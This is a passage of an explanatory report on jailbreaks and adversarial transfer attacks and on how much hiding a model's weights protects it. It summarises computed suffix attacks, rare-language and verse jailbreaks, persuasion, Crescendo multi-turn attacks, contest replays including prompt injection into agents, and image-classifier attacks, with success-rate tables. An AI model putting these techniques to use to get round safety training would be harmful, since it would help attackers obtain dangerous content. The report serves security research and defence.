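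The method worked well on models whose weights the researchers had. A suffix built on the smaller Vicuna succeeded on 98% of 100 new requests, and one built on the smaller Llama 2 succeeded on 84%. AutoPrompt, an earlier method that changes only one preselected position at each step, also reached 98% on Vicuna but only 35% on Llama 2.

### Results on closed models

Zou and colleagues then tried three suffixes on closed models. They had built two using the Vicuna models and one using all four surrogates, and chosen each by its loss on the surrogates. The table shows how many of 388 new requests each model made a reasonable attempt to carry out.

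| What the attacker sent | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The request alone | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| The request and a plain instruction to start agreeably | 5.7% | 13.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| The better of the two Vicuna suffixes | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0.0% | 31.7% |
| The suffix from Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
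| All three suffixes joined into one | 79.6% | 24.2% | 38.4% | 1.3% | 14.4% |
| Up to four tries, one with each suffix above | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

The choice of surrogates mattered a lot, but the best choice depended on the target. The suffix built with Guanaco did far better than the Vicuna suffixes on Claude 1 and slightly worse on GPT-4. An attacker who cannot query the target therefore cannot know in advance which suffix to send.

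Joining the suffixes raised the success rate on GPT-3.5 from 47.4% to 79.6%, still with one try per request. It cut the rate on PaLM-2 by more than half. GPT-4 more often failed to interpret the longer input and responded with a request for clarification.

The last row of the table shows results when each request got several tries. Zou and colleagues sent the suffixes in turn and counted the attack as successful if any of them worked. For PaLM-2 they also checked eight replies to each prompt, giving each request up to 32 chances. PaLM-2 never complied with the plain requests, so repetition alone doesn't explain the 66% success rate against it.

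The four suffixes must have tended to succeed on the same requests, because together they broke only 46.9% of the requests on GPT-4. If their successes had been independent, the three suffixes whose separate rates appear in the table would have broken about 65%.

Claude 2 complied with at most eight of the 388 requests. The paper includes an example of Claude 2 producing harmful content, but the researchers primed it for the request with a word game before using a suffix. The example shows that an attack adapted to Claude 2 could succeed, but it is not evidence that the suffix transferred unaided.

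One of the researchers spent up to 30 seconds rewording each request that had still failed on GPT-3.5, and nearly all of them then succeeded. These successes were not zero-shot, because the researcher chose which requests to reword by looking at GPT-3.5's replies.

Overfitting also reduced transfer, as it had in attacks on image models. During the first half of the search, success on closed models rose as the loss on the surrogates fell. After that, the loss kept falling slowly, but the suffix worked less well on the closed models.

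### The dispute over transfer

Zou and colleagues call their suffix attack universal and transferable. But in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, Meade and colleagues (2024) tested such suffixes on 13 open models and found that they transferred poorly and inconsistently.

They also found that models taught to refuse by fine-tuning on examples of good answers were easy to break with a suffix built on their own weights, while models trained on comparisons between better and worse answers were very hard to break, even with their weights. Vicuna was fine-tuned on example conversations, so it may have been unusually easy to attack. But the distinction is probably not that sharp, because Zou and colleagues reached 84% on Llama 2, which Meta had trained on comparisons.

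The two papers' results conflict less than their titles do. The 2023 attack transferred inconsistently, succeeding on 47% of requests with one closed model and 2% with another. Vicuna's developers had trained it on ChatGPT's output, which Zou and colleagues suggest may explain why the attack worked better on OpenAI's models. The 2023 results are therefore good evidence that computed suffixes can transfer between some pairs of models, but weak evidence about whether they transfer between any particular pair.

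Outsiders cannot tell from the 2.1% success rate on Claude 2 how much hiding its weights helped, because they could not test a suffix built on those weights. If such a suffix had worked 84% of the time, as on Llama 2, hiding the weights would have stopped most attacks. If it had worked only 5% of the time, Claude 2 would have been hard to attack this way even with its weights public, and hiding them would have added little.

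Researchers still report that attacks transfer from open models to much newer closed ones. The description of CyberScoop's September 2026 podcast episode *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards* mentions jailbreaks found on small open-weight models that "transferred straight to frontier systems". It gives no success rates, so it doesn't show whether transfer has become more or less reliable since 2023.

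### Why hand-written jailbreaks work

Jailbreaks written in ordinary language are harder to explain by gradients, because people write them without calculating any. *Jailbroken* (Wei et al., 2023) proposed the usual explanation, that these jailbreaks work because of two weaknesses in how developers train models to refuse.

One weakness that attackers exploit is that training gives a model competing objectives. Developers reward it both for following instructions and for refusing harmful requests, and an attacker can write a prompt that makes these goals conflict. For example, the attacker might ask the model to start its answer agreeably. The instruction looks harmless, and developers penalise models for refusing harmless instructions, so the model tends to follow it. Once the answer has begun agreeably, a refusal is unlikely to follow, because text rarely switches from agreement to refusal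 in mid-answer. Another type of prompt forbids the wording that refusals normally use.

This also explains why Zou and colleagues set out to compute a suffix that produces the same agreeable opening that hand-written prompts ask for. Asking for the opening directly did much worse than the suffix on the closed models they tested, probably because developers already knew about that approach. On Pythia, an open model, both approaches succeeded nearly every time.

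The other weakness is mismatched generalisation. A model learns to understand language from an enormous amount of text but learns to refuse from a much smaller set of examples, so it may understand a request phrased in a way that its safety training never covered. Attackers exploit this by using rare languages, codes and unusual writing styles.

On this account, a more capable model can be more vulnerable than its predecessor. A model that can't read a code can't answer a request written in it, but the next version might be able to read the code before its developers have extended the safety training to cover it.

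The account also gives a reason to expect hand-written attacks to transfer between models. Suppose two models both understand 100 ways of phrasing a request, and each developer's safety training covers 90 of them. If the gaps are unrelated, we would expect only one phrasing to get past both. If both developers missed the same ten, all ten would work on both. With five models, the expected number falls to 0.001 if the gaps are unrelated but stays at ten if they are shared. A style of prompt that works on many models therefore suggests that their developers used similar examples to train them to refuse.

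The explanation is plausible but not settled. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls it a prominent hypothesis and says that researchers still don't understand well enough why particular attacks succeed. The explanation is also easy to apply after the fact, because someone can always say that the safety training didn't cover a prompt that worked.

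A better test would be to predict which new prompts will work. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) tries this by combining techniques that a model resists individually. If safety training teaches a model only to recognise familiar attacks, some combinations should get through. A model that recognised the harmful request itself should resist the combinations too.

### Rare languages, verse and persuasion

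In 2023, researchers at Brown University translated 520 harmful English requests into other languages with a public translation service, sent them to GPT-4 and translated the answers back. GPT-4 complied with less than 1% of the requests in English and 53% in Zulu. It complied with 79% of the requests in at least one of four rare languages.

The procedure was fixed, and nobody rewrote a request in response to GPT-4's answers. But the 79% figure allows four tries, and an attacker would have to read the replies to know which language had worked. The Zulu figure is a fairer measure of a single try.

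This result fits the idea of mismatched generalisation, because GPT-4 could answer in Zulu but its training had apparently included few Zulu examples of what to refuse. Translation worked much less well on the small models that Nguyen and colleagues tested. These models often failed to refuse but seldom gave a useful answer, seemingly because they lacked the language ability the attack needs.

Writing a request as verse is another way to make it less like the examples in a model's safety training. In *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025) put harmful requests into poems and sent them to 25 open and closed models, using a single message for each attack.

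The researchers wrote 20 of the poems by hand, and these succeeded 62% of the time on average. They also had a language model convert 1,200 harmful prose requests into verse, using the same instruction for each. The converted poems succeeded about 43% of the time, well above the rate for the original requests.

The 43% from automatic conversion is the more useful figure for judging the technique. Twenty poems are a small sample, and the writers selected them carefully. A writer can also fit a poem's images and tone to the request, which disguises the request further than verse alone. Automatic conversion leaves less room for skill and selection, and it still worked on many models that shared only the general way developers train them.

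Success rates varied widely between models. For some developers' models, the hand-written poems succeeded more than 90% of the time. All 20 worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro, while none worked on GPT-5 nano, a small model from OpenAI. The attack is therefore not "universal" if that means it works on every model. GPT-5 nano may have recognised the requests, or it may have been too poor at reading poetry to be fooled. These two explanations would have opposite implications for larger models.

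The study was also a preprint that had not been peer reviewed, as *Adversarial versification in portuguese as a jailbreak operator in LLMs* (2025) noted a month later. That paper connects the results to mismatched generalisation. Safety training appears to teach models to recognise harmful intent in instructions written in plain prose, but they don't reliably recognise it in other styles.

Attackers can use persuasion without disguising the request. In 2025, researchers at the Wharton School and elsewhere tested whether techniques that influence people, such as appeals to authority, would also influence GPT-4o mini. They made two requests, one for an insult and one for help making a regulated drug. Across 28,000 conversations, GPT-4o mini complied 72% of the time when the prompt used a persuasion technique and 33% of the time in matched conversations without one.

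The researchers wrote the wording beforehand and did not adapt it to the replies, although some conversations included a preparatory question. The result is limited evidence about jailbreaks in general. GPT-4o mini complied with a third of the requests without persuasion, and asking for an insult is much milder than the requests in the other studies. The study also tested only one model, so it provides no evidence on whether the same wording would work on others.

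### Attacks that adapt to the conversation

An attacker who fails with one message can read the reply and write another. Crescendo, a technique Microsoft described in 2024, starts with harmless questions and gradually moves towards the forbidden subject. Kumari reports in *Explained* (2026) Microsoft's claim that Crescendo could get past safety filters in fewer than ten exchanges.

Crescendo needs no weights, surrogate or gradient, so it is a black-box attack. It is not zero-shot, though, because the attacker chooses each question based on the previous answer. Results for multi-turn attacks like this are not comparable with the single-message results for verse. That includes the results of Cisco's July 2026 test, which allowed the attacker five turns.

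Whether an attacker has seen the target's replies matters for what hiding the weights can achieve. A fixed prompt that works on a model the attacker has never used must exploit something that models share, but an attacker who succeeds after several turns may have got the missing information from the target's replies.

Many jailbreaks fall somewhere in between, because one person tunes a prompt on one model and someone else then sends it unchanged to another.

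### Contests and replayed attacks

Public contests provide many attacks of this kind. Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI systems, offers prizes to people who break models. In a 2025 contest, entrants attacked 22 AI agents, which are models that can act through other software, for example by sending email. Entrants made about 1.8 million attempts to get the agents to break their rules, and more than 60,000 succeeded, or about one in 30.

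Entrants could keep trying and learn from each failure, so the contest mostly measured adaptive attacks. Gray Swan and its partners then replayed a selection of successful attacks on a range of models and found that attacks often transferred between models and between tasks. These replays are close to a zero-shot test, because the attacks' writers didn't adjust them for each new model.

The replayed attacks were selected only from successful attempts, and roughly 97% of the original attempts failed, so the replays look stronger than a new prompt would be. The selected attacks are still the relevant ones for a defender, because an attacker can also collect prompts that have worked before. Many of the contest's attacks hid instructions in material that an agent reads, such as a web page, so their success rates don't apply directly to requests that a user types.

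Gray Swan has since made such replays routine. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, with results up to November 2026, takes its test attacks from 19 public contests. For each of 54 models, it gives the chance that one attempt to get help with chemical or biological weapons will succeed. Some attempts take several messages. The rates for Gemini 4 Neon were 5.7% for chemical weapons and 6.2% for biological weapons. The chemical weapons rate for GPT-6.2 Astra was 1.4%.

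These rates are far below those for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023, but the comparison is rough because the requests and the attacks were different. The rates are still above zero, so an attacker who can make hundreds of attempts may succeed.

Other organisations also send many models the same prompts. Scale AI's *Fortress* uses more than 1,000 adversarial prompts written by experts, and pairs each with a similar harmless request to detect models that refuse too much. Scale AI keeps some of its prompts private because a developer could train a model to score well on published ones without making it more resistant to other attacks. MLCommons, an industry group that runs AI benchmarks, found that none of 39 models did as well under jailbreak attack as in its ordinary safety test. This supports the view that the weakness is widespread, but it doesn't show that a single prompt breaks every model.

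FAR AI ran a more direct comparison in July 2026. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, it used the same attacks under the same conditions on four leading closed models. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that FAR AI collected more than 60 publicly documented techniques and built software to combine them. On each model, it tried 1,000 random combinations and 500 guided by experts. It counted a combination as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one area, such as biological weapons.

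| Model | Found by random search | Found with expert guidance | Approximate cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | more than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | more than $14,200 |

All four developers keep their models' weights secret, so secrecy can't explain the difference between hundreds of jailbreaks and none. FAR AI attributes the difference to the developers' safeguards. Claude Fable 5, for example, comes with separate AI systems, called classifiers, that check for dangerous uses and block them. An attack that works on a language model alone may fail on a product that includes such a classifier.

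The results are also evidence against the idea that a jailbreak that works on one leading model will work on the rest. Hundreds of combinations of public techniques reliably broke Grok 4.5, but none reliably broke the two strongest models. However, developers could study these techniques and defend against them. A private technique might transfer better because no developer has seen it.

A working attack could also exist even though none of the 1,500 attempts succeeded. If 0.3% of random combinations worked on Claude Fable 5, 1,000 random tries would still all fail about 5% of the time. FAR AI itself calls the test a minimum standard.

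In the same month as FAR AI's test, the pseudonymous jailbreaker Pliny the Liberator claimed to have a jailbreak for all models. The claim is unverified. To check it, an independent tester would have to send the same text to a stated list of models, report how many tries each one took, and judge whether the answers were useful. FAR AI's results neither confirm nor refute the claim, because its test used combinations of known techniques.

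### How developers grade jailbreaks

A developer that receives hundreds of reported jailbreaks has to decide which to fix first. In late 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded, released a draft framework for doing so. It covers jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes its four scores, each from 0 to 3:

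- **Capability gain** is how much the jailbreak adds to what an attacker can already do with existing models and tools. A 3 means that the jailbroken model is about as capable in cyberattacks as it would be without safeguards.
- **Capability scope** is the range of tasks that it unlocks. A jailbreak gets 0 if it works for only one action or target, and 3 if it works without redesign for at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack.
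- **Ease of deployment** is how little skill and human effort an attack takes. A 3 means that a novice can use the jailbreak to automate an attack.
- **Ease of discovery** is how easily an attacker can find the jailbreak. A 3 means that anyone can look it up.

The scores combine into a rating from low to critical, and capability gain has the most influence. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December 2026 and advises against relying on the framework before then.

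None of the four scores measures how many models a jailbreak works on. A prompt that makes one model both write malware and find software flaws could get the full 3 for scope, while a prompt that makes ten models perform one specific action, and can't be adapted to other actions, would get 0.

The number of vulnerable models can still affect the rating indirectly, sometimes by lowering it. Capability gain depends on what attackers can already get elsewhere. If a model with weaker safeguards already helps with some attack, a jailbreak that gets the same help from a better-protected model adds little and scores low. This suits a developer who wants to know how much harm its own fix would prevent, but it is less useful for judging the danger of a prompt that breaks many models at once, because an attacker can switch to another model when one is fixed.

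Anthropic had published a similar draft earlier in 2026, with an overall scale from 0 to 4. Its "breadth" score also counts the targets, tasks and types of attack that a jailbreak covers within one model, not the number of models it works on. One example is Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software, which was made public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model find the flaw just before then would have been severe, but the same jailbreak would score 0 today because every security scanner can detect the flaw.

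A jailbreak's spread across models does count in a scheme from 0DIN, a programme that rewards people for reporting flaws in AI systems. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* calculates the score as

score = 10 × (0.25 × BV + 0.15 × BM + 0.3 × RT + 0.3 × FD)

BV is the share of companies whose models the jailbreak affects, and BM is the share of models it affects. RT is the share of subjects to which an attacker can adapt the jailbreak, and FD measures the quality of the answers. Companies count for more than models because models from one company are likely to have the same weakness.

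In 0DIN's example, a jailbreak that affects three of five companies and seven of ten models, works for two of three subjects and has an answer quality of 80% scores 6.95. With everything else unchanged, it would score 5.05 if it affected only one company and one model, and 8.4 if it affected every company and model.

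## How much hidden help the reported attacks had

An attacker without a model's weights may still have its training images, a list of the labels it can return, or a closely related model. Researchers who test attacks often have all of these, because they usually choose both the surrogate and the target. They also adjust the settings and decide what counts as a success, so their success rates may be higher than an outsider could achieve. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reviewed hundreds of papers on transferred attacks and found no standard framework for evaluating them, which may have biased earlier assessments.

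### Shared data, labels and ancestry

Tests of whether attacks transfer between ImageNet models usually use a surrogate and a target trained on the same photographs with the same 1,000 labels. Richards, Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Transfer Attacks With Unknown Data and Class Overlap*, questioned whether a real attacker would know nothing about a company's model yet have its exact training set. Companies often publish what type of model they use but rarely publish their labelled data, so an outsider probably knows less about the data than about the model.

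The main example is a hospital that uses a model to judge pain from patients' faces. Someone seeking drugs might want to fool it and could collect pictures of faces to train a surrogate, but could not query the hospital's model beforehand. Medicine also has many ways of classifying pain, so the attacker would have to guess which labels the model uses. Malware writers have a similar problem, because antivirus products differ in how they sort malware into families.

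Richards and colleagues trained surrogate and target models of the same design and varied how many training examples and categories the two shared. They gave the attacker one attempt, assuming that a failure would alert the defender. A lack of shared data could reduce success considerably, but success did not vary with the amount of overlap as they expected, and the pattern differed between image collections. So even an attacker who knew the overlap could not have predicted the result. Earlier methods for improving transfer made no difference when the attack ran for 250 to 1,000 steps instead of the usual 10 to 100.

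To make the attack more predictable, the researchers calculated the change several times, each time ignoring a random selection of the surrogate's categories, and averaged the results. This prevents the attack from relying on a category that the target may not have, such as a second breed of dog.

*On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting* (Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues, 2025) lists 18 published attacks, including the momentum and random-resizing methods. In nearly all the tests of these attacks, the surrogate and the target shared training images and labels. When Papernot and colleagues attacked digit classifiers, their surrogate shared no training images with the target but had the same ten labels.

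Jalwana and colleagues removed this help by downloading about 2 million pictures from services such as Flickr. They chose up to 25 categories, including tanks, gorillas and submarines, and trained surrogates on about 1,000 pictures of each. They then trained another network, the generator, to turn random noise into changes that fooled the surrogates. The targets were three public networks trained on ImageNet. The table shows the targets' average loss of accuracy, in percentage points, under these attacks and under attacks whose surrogates were trained on ImageNet's own photographs and labels.

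| Surrogates | Web pictures, 14 categories | Web pictures, 25 categories | ImageNet, all 1,000 categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet-V3, DenseNet-121, ResNet-18 | 40.3 | 53.9 | 57.8 |
| MobileNet-V3, DenseNet-121, VGG-11, VGG-16 | 54.7 | 57.1 | 67.5 |
| MobileNet-V3, DenseNet-121, ResNet-18, ResNet-34 | 61.0 | 58.1 | 71.9 |

Without the shared data and labels, the attacks were 4 to 17 points weaker but kept most of their effect. With three surrogates that each recognised only one category, accuracy fell by just 33.6 points.

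These differences don't measure the effect of shared data alone. The ImageNet surrogates had learned from far more photographs, so they may have helped the attacker because they were better models. The attackers without shared data still had some help, since they had searched for pictures using ImageNet's category names and their surrogates included MobileNet, ResNet and VGG networks, the same three families as the targets.

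Jalwana and colleagues then tried to improve the surrogates with queries. They gradually altered a picture from one category towards another, such as from an aircraft carrier to a truck, and queried the target until they found roughly where its label changed. Pictures from either side of that point help a surrogate learn the target's decision boundary. With 10,000 of them per category, the attack improved by 5.1%. Blending pairs of photographs improved it by about 3.5%, with ten times as many pictures. Using three surrogates instead of one gave a larger gain, 13 points, and required no queries.

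A common ancestor can also help the attacker, as with JBXKata005 and KataGo, even if the attacker cannot query the target. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) gives the attacker full access to one surrogate and no access of any kind to the target. Its experiments test whether a particular component, such as the part that processes images, makes systems share faults. That is a good way to isolate a cause, but the results apply only to systems with related components.

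### Working from twenty images, or none

In *Practical No-box Adversarial Attacks against DNNs*, the attacker has no ready-made surrogate model, just at most 20 labelled images from two categories, including the image they want to alter. An ordinary classifier trained on so few images memorises them and learns little that applies to other images.

The researchers trained an auto-encoder instead. This is a network with two parts: an encoder, which turns an image into a code, and a decoder, which turns the code back into an image. They picked one image from each category as its prototype and trained the network to produce that prototype from every image in the category:

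minimise the average of ‖Dec(Enc(x)) − p(x)‖²

Here Enc and Dec are the encoder and decoder, and p(x) is the prototype for the category of image x. If the categories are cats and boats, the network has to produce the same picture of a cat for every cat image, so it must learn to tell cats from boats. The best version had 20 decoders, each with its own pair of prototypes.

The attack then pushes the output away from the right prototype and towards the wrong one. If d₁ and d₂ are the squared distances from the output to the right and wrong prototypes, the attacker changes the image to maximise

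−log( e^(−d₁) / (e^(−d₁) + e^(−d₂)) )

With d₁ = 1 and d₂ = 3, this loss is about 0.13. If the attack swaps the two distances, the loss rises to about 2.13. After 200 steps of this kind, the researchers used another 100 steps to enlarge the effect on the encoder's output, which helps the attack transfer.

*Practical No-box Adversarial Attacks against DNNs* reports that the attack reduced the average accuracy of eight ImageNet models to 31.3%, with changes of up to 0.1 per pixel value on a scale from 0 to 1. An attack built on an ordinary classifier trained on the same few images reduced accuracy to 81.3%, and one built on a ResNet-50 trained on all 1.2 million ImageNet photographs reduced it to 36.3%.

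Twenty images therefore seemed more useful than the whole training set, but the comparison was uneven. The ResNet-50 attack used the plain repeated method for all 300 steps, without the final stage that improves transfer. The 20-image attack also did worse than the ResNet-50 attack against ResNet-152, the target most similar to ResNet-50.

The researchers also attacked Clarifai's celebrity recognition service, training each surrogate on ten pictures of faces. Accuracy fell from 100% to 15.4%, compared with 14.3% for an attack built on a face recognition model trained on millions of images. When they limited the changes to a smaller size, 0.08, the figures were 33.7% and 21.9%, so the attacker with more data had a clearer advantage.

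Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Practical No-box Adversarial Attacks with Training-free Hybrid Image Transformation*, call this attack no-box only "in a loose sense", because it still needs some images and a surrogate. Their own attack needs neither. They blur the photograph to weaken its edges and textures, then add those of a drawn pattern of repeated concentric circles:

x̂ = clip(blur(x) + λ · (c − blur(c)))

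where c is the pattern and λ sets its strength. The early layers of image networks respond mainly to edges and textures, so the circles can drown out the features that identify the object.

When each pixel value could change by at most 25.5 out of 255, the circles fooled ten ordinary ImageNet models on 98.1% of images on average. With a limit of 16, the rate was 88.7%, about the same as the best transferred attack in the comparison. With a limit of 10, the circles fooled specialised classifiers of birds, cars and aircraft on 38.9% of images. The three most robust models misclassified 14% to 21% of the altered images, but they had already misclassified 9% to 15% of the originals, so the circles added only about 5 or 6 percentage points.

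This attack is the closest of the image attacks to a blind one, and it works well mainly on undefended models when the attacker can make large changes. If its drawn circles do as well as a calculated untargeted attack with the same budget, the calculated attack's high success rate doesn't prove that the calculation found a specific fault that the models share.

### Choices made with the target's results in view

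Zhang and colleagues compared pattern shapes, sizes and densities on the same ten models they used for their reported results. They also used larger patterns against the hardened models. Making these comparisons probably helped only a little against the ordinary models, since success hardly changed once the pattern was dense enough and repeated often enough. But someone attacking an unknown model would not have had them.

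Choosing when to stop an attack can also give it hidden help. Suya and colleagues ran transferred attacks for longer than usual and measured success on the target throughout. The attacks fooled the surrogates on every image almost immediately, but success on the target often kept rising. For one targeted attack, it rose from below 20% to nearly 80%. Against a hardened target, a different attack did best after about ten steps and then got worse, although the surrogates' loss kept rising. An attacker who sees only the surrogates cannot tell when to stop, so a researcher who reports the highest success rate reached at any step has used the target to tune the attack.

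Reporting the best of several attempts has a similar effect. Chouldechova and colleagues compare it to a medical trial that measures survival after two years for the new treatment and after three years for the old one. They also distinguish two ways of choosing the best response from a language model. A separate program can choose one response for the judge to grade, or the judge can grade all of them and count any success. The second way assumes the attacker can always recognise the response the judge will accept.

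Errors by the judge matter most when an attack seldom works. If an attack really succeeds with probability p, and the judge accepts a share a of real successes and a share b of failures, the reported rate is

a × p + b × (1 − p)

If the judge counts 90% of successful attacks as successes (a = 0.9) but also 10% of failed ones (b = 0.1), an attack that works 5% of the time will have a measured success rate of 14%, and one that never works will have a rate of 10%. A low measured success rate for a blind attack may therefore come mostly from the judge's mistakes.

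### Comparing attackers with unequal knowledge

Suya and colleagues classify attackers by whether they can query the target before the final attempt, how much of its output they see, how closely their data resemble its training data, and whether they have enough data to train a useful model. The last two are separate because a few images that perfectly match the training data help in a different way than a million loosely related ones.

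Most of the query-free attacks in their survey assume that the attacker has data from the same source as the target's. They found only one that used neither overlapping data nor a ready-made model, and it worked by manipulating fine and coarse detail in the image, as the attack with circles does. They found none designed for an attacker with plenty of data that only partly resemble the target's, although such data are easy to collect from the internet.

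The classification also helped Suya and colleagues overturn a published comparison. The ODS-RGF attack used four surrogates to guide its queries, and its developers reported that it needed fewer queries than Square Attack, which used none. Suya and colleagues gave Square Attack the same four surrogates. They first tried images built on the surrogates, then ran Square Attack only on those that failed to fool the target model.

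| Attack | Surrogates | Success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | none | 100% | 2,317 |
| ODS-RGF | four | 97.7% | 1,242 |
| Square Attack after transfer | four | 100% | 117 |

When both attacks had the same help, the older one needed less than a tenth as many queries as the newer one, ODS-RGF. ODS-RGF's original advantage had come from its surrogate models rather than from using queries more efficiently.

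Evaluations can also underestimate what a blind attacker could do. Many stop the attack too early. According to *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), existing evaluations also use only undefended surrogates. When the attacker could also choose a hardened surrogate, the expected loss of accuracy was 3.73 times as large on CIFAR-10 and 2.15 times as large on ImageNet.

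### The main cases side by side

The classification by Suya and colleagues covers what the attacker knows, but not whether someone tuned the attack's settings on the target. The table adds this and whether a person could carry out the attack without special software. None of these attackers had the target's weights, so the second column shows which other weights they used.

| Attack and target | Other models' weights | Queries before the attack | Link to the target's training data | Tuning on the target | Could a person do it unaided? |
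|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, Clarifai | public image networks | none | none known | none reported | no |
| Mao and colleagues, four cloud services | their own surrogates | none | none known | none, results averaged over 180 versions | no |
| Papernot and colleagues, Amazon and Google | a surrogate trained on the target's answers | 800 | the attackers supplied the data | yes | no |
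| McAfee, car camera | their own classifier | yes | none known | yes | yes, once someone has found the change |
| M-Attack, GPT-4o | three public CLIP models | none | unknown | none reported | no |
| *Practical No-box Adversarial Attacks against DNNs*, Clarifai | small surrogates | none | ten pictures of faces | none reported | no |
| Zhang and colleagues, ten ImageNet models | none | none | none | settings compared on the targets | yes, with an image editor |
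| Pelrine, JBXKata005 | none, but the team could run KataGo | only earlier games in the match | KataGo is a close relative | possible during the match | yes, but software found the strategy |
| Zou and colleagues, one suffix, closed models | Vicuna and Guanaco | none | Vicuna learned from ChatGPT's output | none | no |
| Brown University, GPT-4 in Zulu | none | none for a single try | none | none of the wording | yes, with a translation service |
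| Bisconti and colleagues, automatic verse | none | none | none | none reported | yes, by writing the verse |
| Crescendo, chat models | none | yes, during the conversation | none | yes | yes |

Under a strict definition, an attack is blind only if the attackers sent the target model nothing beforehand, had no closely related model, did not deliberately use data that overlapped with the target's, and did not tune the attack on the target. The success rate must also come from single attempts scored by a reasonable judge.

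Among the image attacks, the test of cloud services by Mao and colleagues meets this standard best, because they did not pick out their most successful version. Its average success rates were low. The attack on Clarifai by Liu and colleagues also meets the standard, as does M-Attack on GPT-4o if a success has to match more than half of the keywords.

Among the attacks that used computed suffixes, the one with the least hidden help had a 37.6% success rate on Claude 1, using the suffix from Vicuna and Guanaco. It did not benefit from Vicuna's link to ChatGPT or from the repeated replies allowed for PaLM-2. But an attacker who couldn't test suffixes on Claude 1 first could not have known to choose that one.

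Attacks using verse and rare languages also qualify under the strict reading, and they needed no surrogate model that could have contained hidden information about the target. The automatically converted poems are stronger evidence than the Zulu prompts, since Zulu may stand out partly because the researchers tried several languages.

The attacks by Papernot and colleagues, McAfee's tape, Crescendo and Pelrine's match as a whole count as zero-shot black-box attacks only under a looser definition, which requires just that the attackers lacked the weights. The program trained to beat KataGo faced a stricter test when it played two other Go programs, and it rarely beat them. The attack with circles meets a strict standard for data and queries, but a less strict one for its settings.

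The looser cases still matter to many defenders, because the help that makes an experiment unrealistic for one company may be available to another company's attackers. If a developer fine-tunes a public model, attackers can practise on the original, which is similar. If it trains on a public dataset, they can download the same data, and if it sells access to its model, they can query it as customers. For a model trained on ImageNet, the 72-point loss of accuracy in the test by Jalwana and colleagues would be a better guide to risk than the 58-point loss without shared data.

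The attacker also has to find out which public model the target resembles. Suya and colleagues note that attackers can sometimes identify a model's family by querying it, and that knowing the family can by itself improve an attack. But in the example from Richards and colleagues, the hospital's pain detector was trained on private pictures with the hospital's own labels, and outsiders can't query it, so the strict results are the ones that apply.

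## What hiding the weights still prevents

Researchers can test how much secrecy protects a model by attacking it twice, first with its own weights and then with only the weights of other models. The difference in success, called the white-box gap, roughly measures how much having the model's weights helps an attacker.

### The same model with and without its weights

*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) reports this comparison for five ImageNet networks. The attack changes each pixel value by up to 16 out of 256, in a single step towards the label to which the network gives the lowest probability. The table shows each network's error rate on 10,000 altered images, including mistakes it would have made on the unaltered versions. The last column is the rate under the most successful attack built on one of the other four networks.

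| Target | Attack built with the target's weights | Best attack built on another network |
|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 69.6% | 43.8% |
| Inception v4 | 60.2% | 39.2% |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 50.7% | 38.0% |
| Hardened Inception v3 | 26.6% | 36.3% |
| Hardened Inception-ResNet v2 | 21.4% | 31.0% |

The attacker did between 13 and 26 percentage points worse without the weights on the three ordinary networks, but about 10 points better without them on the two hardened networks, which had been trained on one-step attacks against themselves.

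This odd result comes from the hardened networks' training, which rewarded them for making the one-step attack fail. A network can do that by becoming robust, or by curving its loss so sharply around each image that the gradient there points in a useless direction. Tramèr and colleagues found evidence of the latter. The change calculated in one step had a cosine similarity of 0.13 with the change calculated in many steps for the ordinary Inception v3, but only 0.02 for the hardened version. An attacker who has the weights can get around the problem by taking a small random step before calculating the gradient, or by ignoring the weights and using a surrogate. A negative gap therefore suggests that the white-box attack was weak.

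Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (2023) found in *PubDef* that the gap was very large for one model and zero for another. PubDef is a way of training an image classifier to resist attacks built on public models. The researchers combined 24 public models with 11 attack methods to make 264 transferred attacks, and recorded each classifier's accuracy under the attack that lowered it most.

| Training | CIFAR-10, no attack | CIFAR-10, worst transferred attack | ImageNet, no attack | ImageNet, worst transferred attack |
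|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.3% | 0.0% | 80.4% | 0.0% |
| Hardened against white-box attacks | 85.3% | 68.8% | 63.0% | 36.2% |
| PubDef | 96.1% | 88.6% | 78.6% | 63.0% |

The PubDef model's training was designed to take advantage of the weights being secret. A repeated gradient attack that used the model's own weights reduced its accuracy to 0%, so on CIFAR-10 access to the weights let an attacker lower accuracy by a further 88.6 points. Secrecy did not protect the ordinary model, which had no such training, because the worst transferred attack had already reduced its accuracy to zero.

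The figures are for the best of 264 attacks, which gave the attacker considerable help. Sitawarin and colleagues made this assumption deliberately, and they think an attacker could pick a good surrogate with a few queries. The assumption makes 88.6% a cautious figure for attacks of this kind, but it also means that the ordinary model's zero overstates what a single blind attempt would achieve.

### Changing the model itself

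Besides choosing inputs, an attacker with the weights can change the model itself, which no input sent to a remote service can do. The simplest way is to fine-tune the model on examples of the behaviour the attacker wants.

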